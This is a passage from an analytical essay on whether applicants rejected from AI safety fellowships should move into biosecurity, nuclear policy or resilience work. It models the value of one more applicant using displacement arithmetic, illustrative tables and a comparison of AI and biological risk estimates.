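Software skills can transfer to biosecurity work on sequencing data. SecureBio's bioinformatics job is open to people who are very strong in either software or bioinformatics and want to learn the other. Candidates need two years' professional experience and expertise in at least three of nine listed skills, only two of which are specifically biological.

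*SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (Kaufman, 2026) advertises two more jobs that need no biology. Kaufman's team processes over 50 billion pairs of short genetic sequences a week and wants to cut the processing time from about twelve hours to two. He puts the jobs at roughly levels 4 to 6 on Google's scale, where new graduates usually start at level 3. A Yale computer science student who had already spent a year at Palantir and Amazon replied to an earlier hiring notice that they probably weren't experienced enough for SecureBio. Lack of software experience therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle for junior engineers than lack of biology.

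Fellowships have looser entry requirements. One mentor in the MATS biosecurity track asks only for an interest in the subject and some experience of Python or statistical modelling. *Evan Fields* describes another project, which explores a new way of flagging suspicious genetic sequences. The project has no clean set of correct answers to test against, so a junior engineer could write the program but might struggle to tell a real discovery from a contaminated sample or a bug.

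Kaufman came to biosecurity from software engineering. He found that programming, data analysis, technical writing, project management and managing people all carried over, though he would have liked to know more data analysis. Few junior applicants have managed people. Kaufman warned that his list may not help others much, because it depends on what he was already good at and what his new job required.

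### Policy writing and operations

The policy researcher could apply to the same SecureBio mentor group to work on threat models, which are accounts of how somebody might cause harm and what would stop them. MATS asks for sceptical, analytical people for this work who write clearly and enjoy case studies. One possible project would study how growth in the computing power used to run AI models will affect the spread of dangerous biological abilities. Someone who has written about AI regulation already knows a good part of that subject.

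*Byron Cohen*, a mentor's page for MATS applicants, also puts writing and independent research ahead of technical skills. Cohen advises DARPA, an American military research agency, on biosecurity. He prefers applicants with engineering experience and basic familiarity with biological risk, but requires neither. One project he proposes is to study how police find people who share child abuse material and see what this suggests about catching people who misuse AI for biology. He plans to meet his fellow for only half an hour twice a week and says this won't suit anyone who needs a lot of structure, so an applicant whom another mentor rejected for lacking independence would have the same problem here.

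Franz and Alexanian collected anonymous advice from twelve biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours. One thought capable young people could probably find mentors and good career paths more easily in policy than in technical work. The expert was describing a shift in funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, so the advice is probably out of date. Several of the new fellowships include technical projects.

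Another expert suggested specific projects for a young person. One was to help a company that makes tools for synthetic biology add safeguards, and to record the costs and difficulties. Another was to estimate the costs and benefits of an existing disease-surveillance project. The engineer could try the first, and the policy researcher could try the second after reading some health economics. Each would first have to persuade an organisation to work with them.

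Operations jobs can be easier to enter. *Biosecurity Research Manager* advertises a London post for early-career people, with an April 2026 deadline. The manager guides eight to twelve fellows and comments on their drafts and methods. Someone who has completed an AI safety fellowship will know how such programmes work. It is surprising that the employer will consider juniors, given that AI safety organisations say research managers are hard to find.

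*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* also calls for founders, chiefs of staff and people with supply-chain experience who could take on mask stockpiles. Organising a conference or a student group prepares someone somewhat for running a fellowship, but very little for buying 30 million respirators. The post suggests that students start biosecurity groups at their universities or persuade older professionals to change career. Students could start on either immediately, although neither is a job.

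### Nuclear policy and resilience

Nuclear policy suits the policy researcher better than the engineer. Reviews like Miller and Klinger's depend on close reading of official documents, which a good AI policy researcher has practised. A physics degree isn't essential for nuclear policy, a comparison Snyder-Beattie used when he told 80,000 Hours that people don't necessarily need biology for biosecurity.

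But Miller and Klinger were insiders who could see the war plans. An outsider could learn the main treaties and the size of each arsenal in a few months, but would have no access to the classified documents. Citizenship rules also keep most foreigners out of the NNSA and Scoville fellowships. Scoville also covers AI, so an AI policy researcher who won a place might not move into nuclear work.

An engineer could write software to help analysts examine satellite images of missile bases. There are probably few such jobs outside government, because the teams there are small.

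ALLFED could use both applicants, at least as volunteers. The engineer might model how crops or water pipes would cope with a nuclear winter, but the work on converting cars and ovens takes mechanical skill. The policy researcher could work on the campaign to pause biofuel production in a food shock, but ALLFED's paid policy job calls for managerial experience. Four former ALLFED volunteers have moved into paid biosecurity jobs, according to a forum comment from the organisation.

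### Doctorates, clearances and sensitive knowledge

Both applicants would need years to qualify for laboratory jobs. SecureBio wanted its metagenomics scientist to have a doctorate and two years of applied experience, or a master's degree and five years of experience. If a doctorate takes five years and a master's degree two, either route takes about seven years after a first degree. The work also requires a lot of hands-on sequencing, which nobody can learn from an online course.

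Biosafety officers, who make sure that laboratories handle pathogens safely, usually come to the job from general health and safety or from laboratory research. One expert Franz and Alexanian interviewed thought that the most successful officers generally had a master's degree or doctorate in biology. The same expert thought research on how laboratory accidents happen was badly neglected, but said there weren't yet any careers in it.

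Qualifying for security clearance can take longer than earning a doctorate. The AI Security Institute's biology job requires Developed Vetting, a high level of British clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence. The first level of clearance for the job normally requires five. Someone who moved to Britain at 18 would normally qualify for Developed Vetting at 28, and the median MATS fellow is 27.

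The United States has openings for programmers in biodefence as well. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Software Engineer* (2026) advertises a job in a group that builds software and AI tools for biological data, partly to meet military needs. Work like this often requires American citizenship. One of the anonymous experts recommended biodefence to citizens of the United States, Britain and a few other countries, such as Germany and Sweden. That recommendation excludes a large share of AI safety applicants.

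Biosecurity employers also have to trust people with information that could help an attacker. SecureBio asks its bioinformatics engineers to be discreet with sensitive material, and it checks two or three references. One expert warned newcomers against working alone, because they could do harm without realising it. A newcomer who has worked with a known mentor can earn employers' trust more easily, which is another reason a fellowship is worth more than the skills it teaches.

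### Whether newcomers need biology

Several people who recruit for biosecurity say that a biology background isn't necessary, and Snyder-Beattie has the best evidence. About half of his team at Coefficient Giving have a background in biology. He studied economics, and others came from physics or business. One of the people he considers to have had the most impact was a software engineer at Amazon and then ran a start-up. He agreed, though, that specialist knowledge helps in work on medical countermeasures.

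His examples show that biology is optional for some roles, but not that junior applicants are ready for them. Half is also a high proportion, so biology presumably helps. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* makes the same claim about biology, but also says the field tends to suit mid-career and senior people.

Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, argues that a number of generalists should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She works with Snyder-Beattie and partly relies on his view of the risks. She thinks the move should appeal especially to people trained in engineering or the hard sciences, such as mechanical engineers, materials scientists and physicists. She also expects it to suit people who like technical problems with quick feedback but aren't a good fit for machine-learning research. Neither of the two applicants fits these descriptions very well. The engineer has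 the wrong engineering background for work on masks and air filters, and the policy researcher may prefer the political work that Ajeya expects people to be glad to leave.

In *Beyond Borders, Beyond Biases*, a staff member at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, gives a much less encouraging account. They describe taking a decade to enter global biological policy, despite having worked for over 15 years where science, technology and biosafety meet. They faced several obstacles: they did not know where to apply, were not an American citizen, and lived outside Washington without the right contacts.

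The staff member had a relevant background and still couldn't get in, which is consistent with the claim about biology but suggests that the recruiters' reassurance leaves out what stops many people. The staff member joined NTI in 2022. Pivotal and MATS have since offered biosecurity places to people of any nationality, so the first step should now be easier, but the citizenship rules for government jobs still apply.

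### People who have made the move

Snyder-Beattie gives one clear example of someone who moved from AI safety to biosecurity. Emma (he doesn't give her surname) studied mechanical engineering, went into AI safety, briefly ran METR and now works on protective equipment. Her case shows that the move is possible, but her engineering degree and experience running an organisation make her very different from a typical rejected applicant.

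Aman Patel is closer in seniority to junior applicants. MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards* lists a bachelor's degree in computational neuroscience for him and no doctorate. He led special projects at Blueprint Biosecurity before joining Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team in March 2026, and he now mentors fellows. He may not have worked in AI safety before moving into biosecurity.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people move from AI safety into the other fields. Snyder-Beattie says some of the top people in biosecurity started with his team's career-transition grants, but he gives no number and doesn't say which fields they left. The first biosecurity fellows at MATS were due to finish on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many will find jobs.

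### How much of the queue could move

A shortage of people with suitable skills is probably not the main limit. MATS's mentors considered but turned down 393 people in summer 2026. If half of them could test models, analyse data or write about biosecurity policy after a few months' study, one round of one programme would supply nearly 200 people, more than Bakerlee counts in all of biosecurity.

The number of openings is a much tighter limit. If biosecurity grew from 160 people to 240 in a year, and half of the 80 new jobs went to people from the AI safety queue, 40 of them would get jobs. If biosecurity fellowships had 100 places a year for beginners, counting the tracks inside AI safety programmes, and half went to people from the same queue, that would add 50, though some of these fellows would later be among the 40 hired. If Bakerlee found an owner for each of his ten projects, and each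 owner hired five people, filling half of those jobs from the queue would add another 25.

The total is 115. That is 0.8% of the people who fail to find a place in AI safety each year if there are 15,000 of them, and 2.3% if there are only 5,000. All these assumptions are guesses, and half is a generous share because biologists and public health specialists will want the same openings. Nuclear policy and resilience would probably add only a few paid posts.

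The people most worth redirecting may be applicants who scored poorly, rather than those who narrowly missed a place. MATS marked down empirical applicants whose experience was far from its mentors' work. A mechanical engineer or a former logistics manager could easily have lost marks this way, but would be more useful for work on a mask stockpile than someone who nearly got a place to study language models.

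## What oversubscription implies for the value of one more applicant

A programme that rejects 95% of its applicants could usually fill its places about as well without any one of them, so one more average applicant adds little. This isn't true of an outstanding applicant, or of someone who takes a post that would otherwise stay empty. The rejection rate can't show whether an applicant would do more good in another field.

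### The person who loses the place

If a programme has a fixed number of places, each person it admits takes a place that somebody else would have had. This is called displacement. The newcomer adds only the difference between her work and the displaced person's. But the displaced person will do something else instead, and so would the newcomer if the programme had rejected her. The expected value of an application is therefore

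p × [(Y − X) + (D − A)] − C

Here p is the chance of admission, Y is the value of the work the newcomer would do if admitted, and X is the value of the work the displaced person would have done in that place. D is the value of what the displaced person does next, A is the value of what the newcomer would otherwise have done, and C is the cost of applying.

80,000 Hours used to promote a cruder version of this argument, sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero because somebody else would have done it. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) because it worried the argument had put people off good jobs. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, in which case X is zero. The best candidate may be much better than the next, which makes Y − X large. And the displaced person may do useful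 work elsewhere, which raises D.

A displaced applicant may displace someone else. Suppose a newcomer whose work is worth 130 takes a place from someone whose work is worth 110. That person takes another place from someone whose work is worth 105, who takes a third from someone whose work is worth 90, who then leaves the field. If the places are equally productive, the field gains 20 + 5 + 15 = 40, which is the difference in value between the newcomer's work and that of the person who left. Comparing the newcomer only with the first person displaced would give a gain of 20.

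### An average and an outstanding applicant

Suppose the weakest fellow a programme admits does work worth 100 points over ten weeks. An average applicant has a 3% chance of getting in, roughly the rate at which MATS mentors ranked the middle fifth of empirical applicants. If admitted, she would do slightly better work than the person she displaced. An outstanding applicant has a 25% chance and would do twice as much, but would also do good work without the fellowship. The average applicant spends six hours applying and the outstanding one 22, and each loses whatever they would otherwise have produced in that time.

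| Applicant and field | p | Y | X | D | A | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, AI safety | 3% | 105 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Outstanding, AI safety | 25% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Average, field with fewer suitable applicants | 15% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Outstanding, field with fewer suitable applicants | 50% | 150 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 3.3 | 21.7 |
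| Average, post that would stay empty | 15% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

All the numbers are invented. The average applicant's result in AI safety is so close to zero that its sign means little. Her result is higher in the other field, even though she is worse at the work, because she is more likely to get in and the person she displaces is weaker.

An applicant's expected value depends most on her advantage over the person she displaces. If the outstanding applicant's chance of getting into AI safety halves, her expected value is still 4.2. If her advantage over the displaced person halves, her expected value falls to −0.8, because she could have done useful work elsewhere. The advantage can be negative, since a programme may misjudge two applicants and admit the worse one.

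Nobody publishes figures on how much better an accepted applicant is than the person who would otherwise have taken their place, but MATS's waiting list suggests that the gap is small for people who only just get into a fellowship. The gap seems larger for jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the few applicants who have what an employer wants often get several offers. An employer whose first choice goes elsewhere may then have to hire someone much weaker or leave the job unfilled.

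The table also assumes that a point of work is equally valuable in both fields. If a point in the smaller field is worth less than about half a point in AI safety, the average applicant should prefer AI safety. For the outstanding applicant, the threshold is about 0.8 of a point, because she gives up more by leaving AI safety. The length of either queue is not evidence of how much a point in one field is worth relative to the other.

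### Places without a runner-up

Some employers don't have a fixed number of places. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take a job from anyone else.

An AI safety fellowship is in the same position if it can't fill all its places because too few applicants are suitable. An applicant can't tell this from the rejection rate, which could be just as high if the programme had filled every place and turned away excellent people. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A candidate with an offer could reasonably ask this, though few people would risk it in a first interview.

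Displacement can also lower estimates of the value of training newcomers. 80,000 Hours says BlueDot Impact has reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work on AI safety full-time. It argues that if the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, that equals nearly 100 careers. But if other people would have filled those jobs, the field gained only the difference in quality. If BlueDot's graduates were 20% better than the people they displaced, the gain would be closer to 20 careers. BlueDot probably also counts AI safety jobs more broadly than the usual headcount does, since that headcount puts the whole field at only 1,100 people.

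### Whether a queue can be a sign of neglect

A field with too few mentors can have a long queue of applicants and still do far too little work for the size of its problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* calls the area highly neglected and also warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get. A shortage of mentors makes another mentor valuable, but it doesn't do the same for another applicant who needs mentoring.

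A newcomer who might later become a mentor displaces someone who might have become one too, which weakens the argument some people make that future mentoring makes a competitive field more attractive. Suppose one trainee in ten becomes a mentor, as in the earlier model of mentor growth, and the newcomer is three times as likely as that to become one. Admitting her then adds 0.2 mentors in expectation. With a 3% chance of admission, her application adds 0.006 mentors, and only after several years, when the shortage may have eased.

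Someone who learns to supervise elsewhere, for example by managing engineers for five years or taking a doctorate in an ordinary machine-learning department, doesn't use up any of AI safety's scarce mentoring. If she then moves into the field and supervises others, she adds to its supply of mentoring.

80,000 Hours' advisers made a similar distinction in a public question-and-answer session. An applicant who had tried at least five fellowships, with between 6 and 31 applicants for each place, asked what to do about the lack of mentors and jobs. The advisers conceded that the mentor shortage makes it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety, but still thought trying was often a good idea for people who suit the work. They said the shortage was much less severe for people who come through academia or software engineering, which they recommended over fellowships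 anyway, and for people who work on governance. They also thought machine-learning skills would be useful in policy, information security or a well-paid job that funds donations.

The point about governance no longer looks right. GovAI accepted under 0.5% of applications in 2025, and MATS made fewer offers per applicant in policy than in empirical research. The advice about academia and software is stronger because it relies on training that the field doesn't have to provide.

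### Creating a place instead of taking one

A newcomer who creates a new job doesn't take an existing one from another candidate. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by a founder of Apollo Research in 2023, argues that existing organisations were growing too slowly to hire all the good people they rejected. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one is for people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based this guess on his own hiring round and conversations, without a formal method.

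He wanted funders to offer small groups a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, so a group of five would cost up to $1.5 million. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff couldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. In the formula, this amounts to assuming that X and A are both close to zero.

That leaves out the effort of choosing whom to fund. Ajeya Cotra, then Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety research, replied that she would be excited to fund some new organisations, but had a higher bar for paying someone to found one than for paying the same person to train, because inexperienced founders often ran into complications. She also lacked the staff to assess every plausible proposal. The funder has far more to spend now but is still short of grantmakers,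 so a weak proposal can take their attention from a better one, much as a weak fellow takes a mentor's time.

Academic posts may be a more efficient way to add people to AI safety. A doctoral student who works on AI safety in an ordinary computer science department has probably displaced somebody who would have studied something else. AI safety then gains nearly all of her work, while the other subject loses the work the displaced student would have done.

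Other people start working without a post. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months spent mainly on applications, which the writer found discouraging. It recommends finding out who is already working on a problem and offering them specific help for free. One contributor recalls handing over an organisation that runs a set of AI safety websites to a volunteer, Bryce Robertson, who had been helping competently for a while. This worked well, but volunteers whose offers went nowhere have less reason to write about them.

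Few people can afford to work for free full-time. Commenters pointed out that many applicants have children, student debt or no family support, and one recommended having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned. Others suggested a few hours a week alongside a job. Commenters disagreed about why so many people need to work for free. One said there wasn't enough money for more jobs, while others thought the field had money but too few people to choose projects and supervise them.

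Rejection is also weaker evidence of low ability than it feels. An experienced machine-learning engineer who had led a team commented on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that many safety organisations had rejected him over the previous year and a half. He later added that the discussion had put him in touch with someone who offered him a good position. Another application might not have led to such an offer.

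### What a rejected applicant keeps

The formula leaves out the skills an applicant learns while preparing. If her chance of admission is 3%, the case for three months of preparation depends almost entirely on how useful it would be to her if she were rejected. Learning to run experiments on language models may be worthwhile if it helps her get another job, but learning one mentor's research agenda in detail probably isn't. A skill that helps her may not help the field, since she might use it to make AI systems more capable.

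Benjamin Todd gave similar advice in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. He recommended applying for as many jobs and fellowships as possible. He suggested that people who get no offers spend one or two years learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a start-up, in government or at an organisation working on another cause. He said they could also help from their existing job, for example by donating.

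Donations involve much less displacement, because few people give away a large share of their income. A rejected engineer who earns $200,000 and gives 10% to ALLFED would pay for a quarter of a researcher's position there. Todd's example was METR, which he said had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next three months. He thought money would help it hire better people, but METR's founder says talent limits her team more than money does, so ALLFED is probably the clearer case for donating.

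### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a calculator for people put off by low acceptance rates. The calculator adds the stipend to the fellowship's other benefits, subtracts the income the applicant would give up, and multiplies the result by the chance of admission. It then adds £10 for what the applicant learns by applying and subtracts the value of the time spent.

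One of its examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance. The stipend is £7,500, she puts the other benefits at £8,000, and she would give up £3,000 of part-time pay. Applying takes four hours, which she values at £20 each. The result is

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180

The first applicant should apply even though she will almost certainly fail. In a second example, a professional has a 10% chance of success but would give up £16,000 of salary. She values her time at £60 an hour and the other benefits at £10,000. A three-hour application is worth −£20 to her and a two-hour one £40, so she should either write a short application or not apply.

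This is a sensible way to decide whether to spend an afternoon on a form, but the chance of admission is the hardest number to estimate, and Pivotal offers little help beyond suggesting that applicants compare themselves with past fellows. One commenter objected that people who already apply to as many things as they can manage would be giving up another application rather than free time. Pivotal answered that the value people put on their time mostly accounts for this. But if an unpaid place would be useful to them, such people might do better to spend those hours applying to SPAR, which accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025.

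The calculator also mainly measures the benefit to the applicant. She can include the good she expects to do, but the calculator doesn't subtract the good the displaced person would have done. Suppose £5,000 of the undergraduate's £8,000 is the value of her contribution to AI safety, and the displaced person would have contributed 10% less. Her application is then worth 0.02 × £500 = £10 to the field, less than the £80 of time it takes. The stipend doesn't count, because somebody would have received it anyway.

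*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* uses a simple model to show that a field may also benefit from many attempts to enter it even if most fail. The people who fail bear the losses, which are largest for those who give up an established career. Suppose someone on unpaid leave loses $8,000 a month, sends four applications a month, and would gain $100,000 from getting a post. She breaks even on average if each application has a 2% chance of success. At 1%, she loses an average of $4,000 a month, although the field might still benefit from her attempt. According to the article, nobody can tell a healthy failure rate from a wasteful one without data on how often such attempts succeed.

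### Comparing AI safety with biosecurity

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra urged generalists to move to biosecurity, even though she put the risk of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology. She argued that biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, while such work was harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety. In *julianhazell's quick takes*, julianhazell agreed that generalists who get things done should strongly consider the move, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about it a great deal either.

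Her risk figures don't show that biosecurity is understaffed relative to AI safety. At their midpoints, AI is 12.5 times as risky, and AI safety has between 7 and 19 times as many people. Suppose the share of a risk that one more person removes is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. If AI safety has 1,100 people, one more would do about 1.8 times as much good there as in biosecurity. If it has 3,000, one more would do 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. Her argument therefore relies heavily on biosecurity work being easier. Someone who thought AI was only three times as risky could reach the same conclusion from the headcounts, without assuming that biosecurity work is easier.

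The replies to her post show how uncertain the risks are. David Thorstad said there was little evidence that biology posed an existential risk, and that the scenarios he had heard weren't very plausible. Snyder-Beattie replied that he would consider mirror life an existential risk if nobody prepared for it. Someone persuaded by Thorstad to cut the figure for biological risk to a tenth of its value would estimate that one more person does roughly 7 to 18 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, unless they thought biosecurity work was much easier.

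Eli Lifland asked what the 1% to 3% included. Ajeya thought it covered people using AI to make pathogens, but not a misaligned AI using pathogens to take over. Biosecurity might also help against such a takeover, so her comparison slightly favours AI. Lifland also argued that AI work could affect how good the future is, as well as whether humanity survives. Ajeya agreed that this was a strong reason for some people to stay in AI, but said most generalists there worked on takeover and everyday misuse, which she considered fairly comparable to biological risk.

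Her advice was for people already working on AI, so how much AI safety loses when someone follows it depends on who would replace them. The loss is small if another good generalist is easy to find. But she had in mind people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done, and AI safety employers say some of these people are hard to find. A chief of staff who leaves for biosecurity may leave a post empty for months, while a junior policy researcher probably won't.

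### Why a queue can't rank the fields

According to 80,000 Hours, the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people contacted it about a job helping to run the programme. Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with around 300 in other kinds of AI safety fellowship. A large number of applicants for research places is therefore poor evidence about the value of someone who could run a fellowship.

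Acceptance rates also vary widely within AI safety. In 2025, SPAR's was about 40 times GovAI's, mostly for reasons unrelated to how much the world needs either kind of work. Ranking fields by acceptance rate would make nuclear policy look more crowded than AI safety, because the consortium funded only 2.4% of its applicants. A new grant to the consortium would make the field look less crowded without changing the risk of nuclear war.
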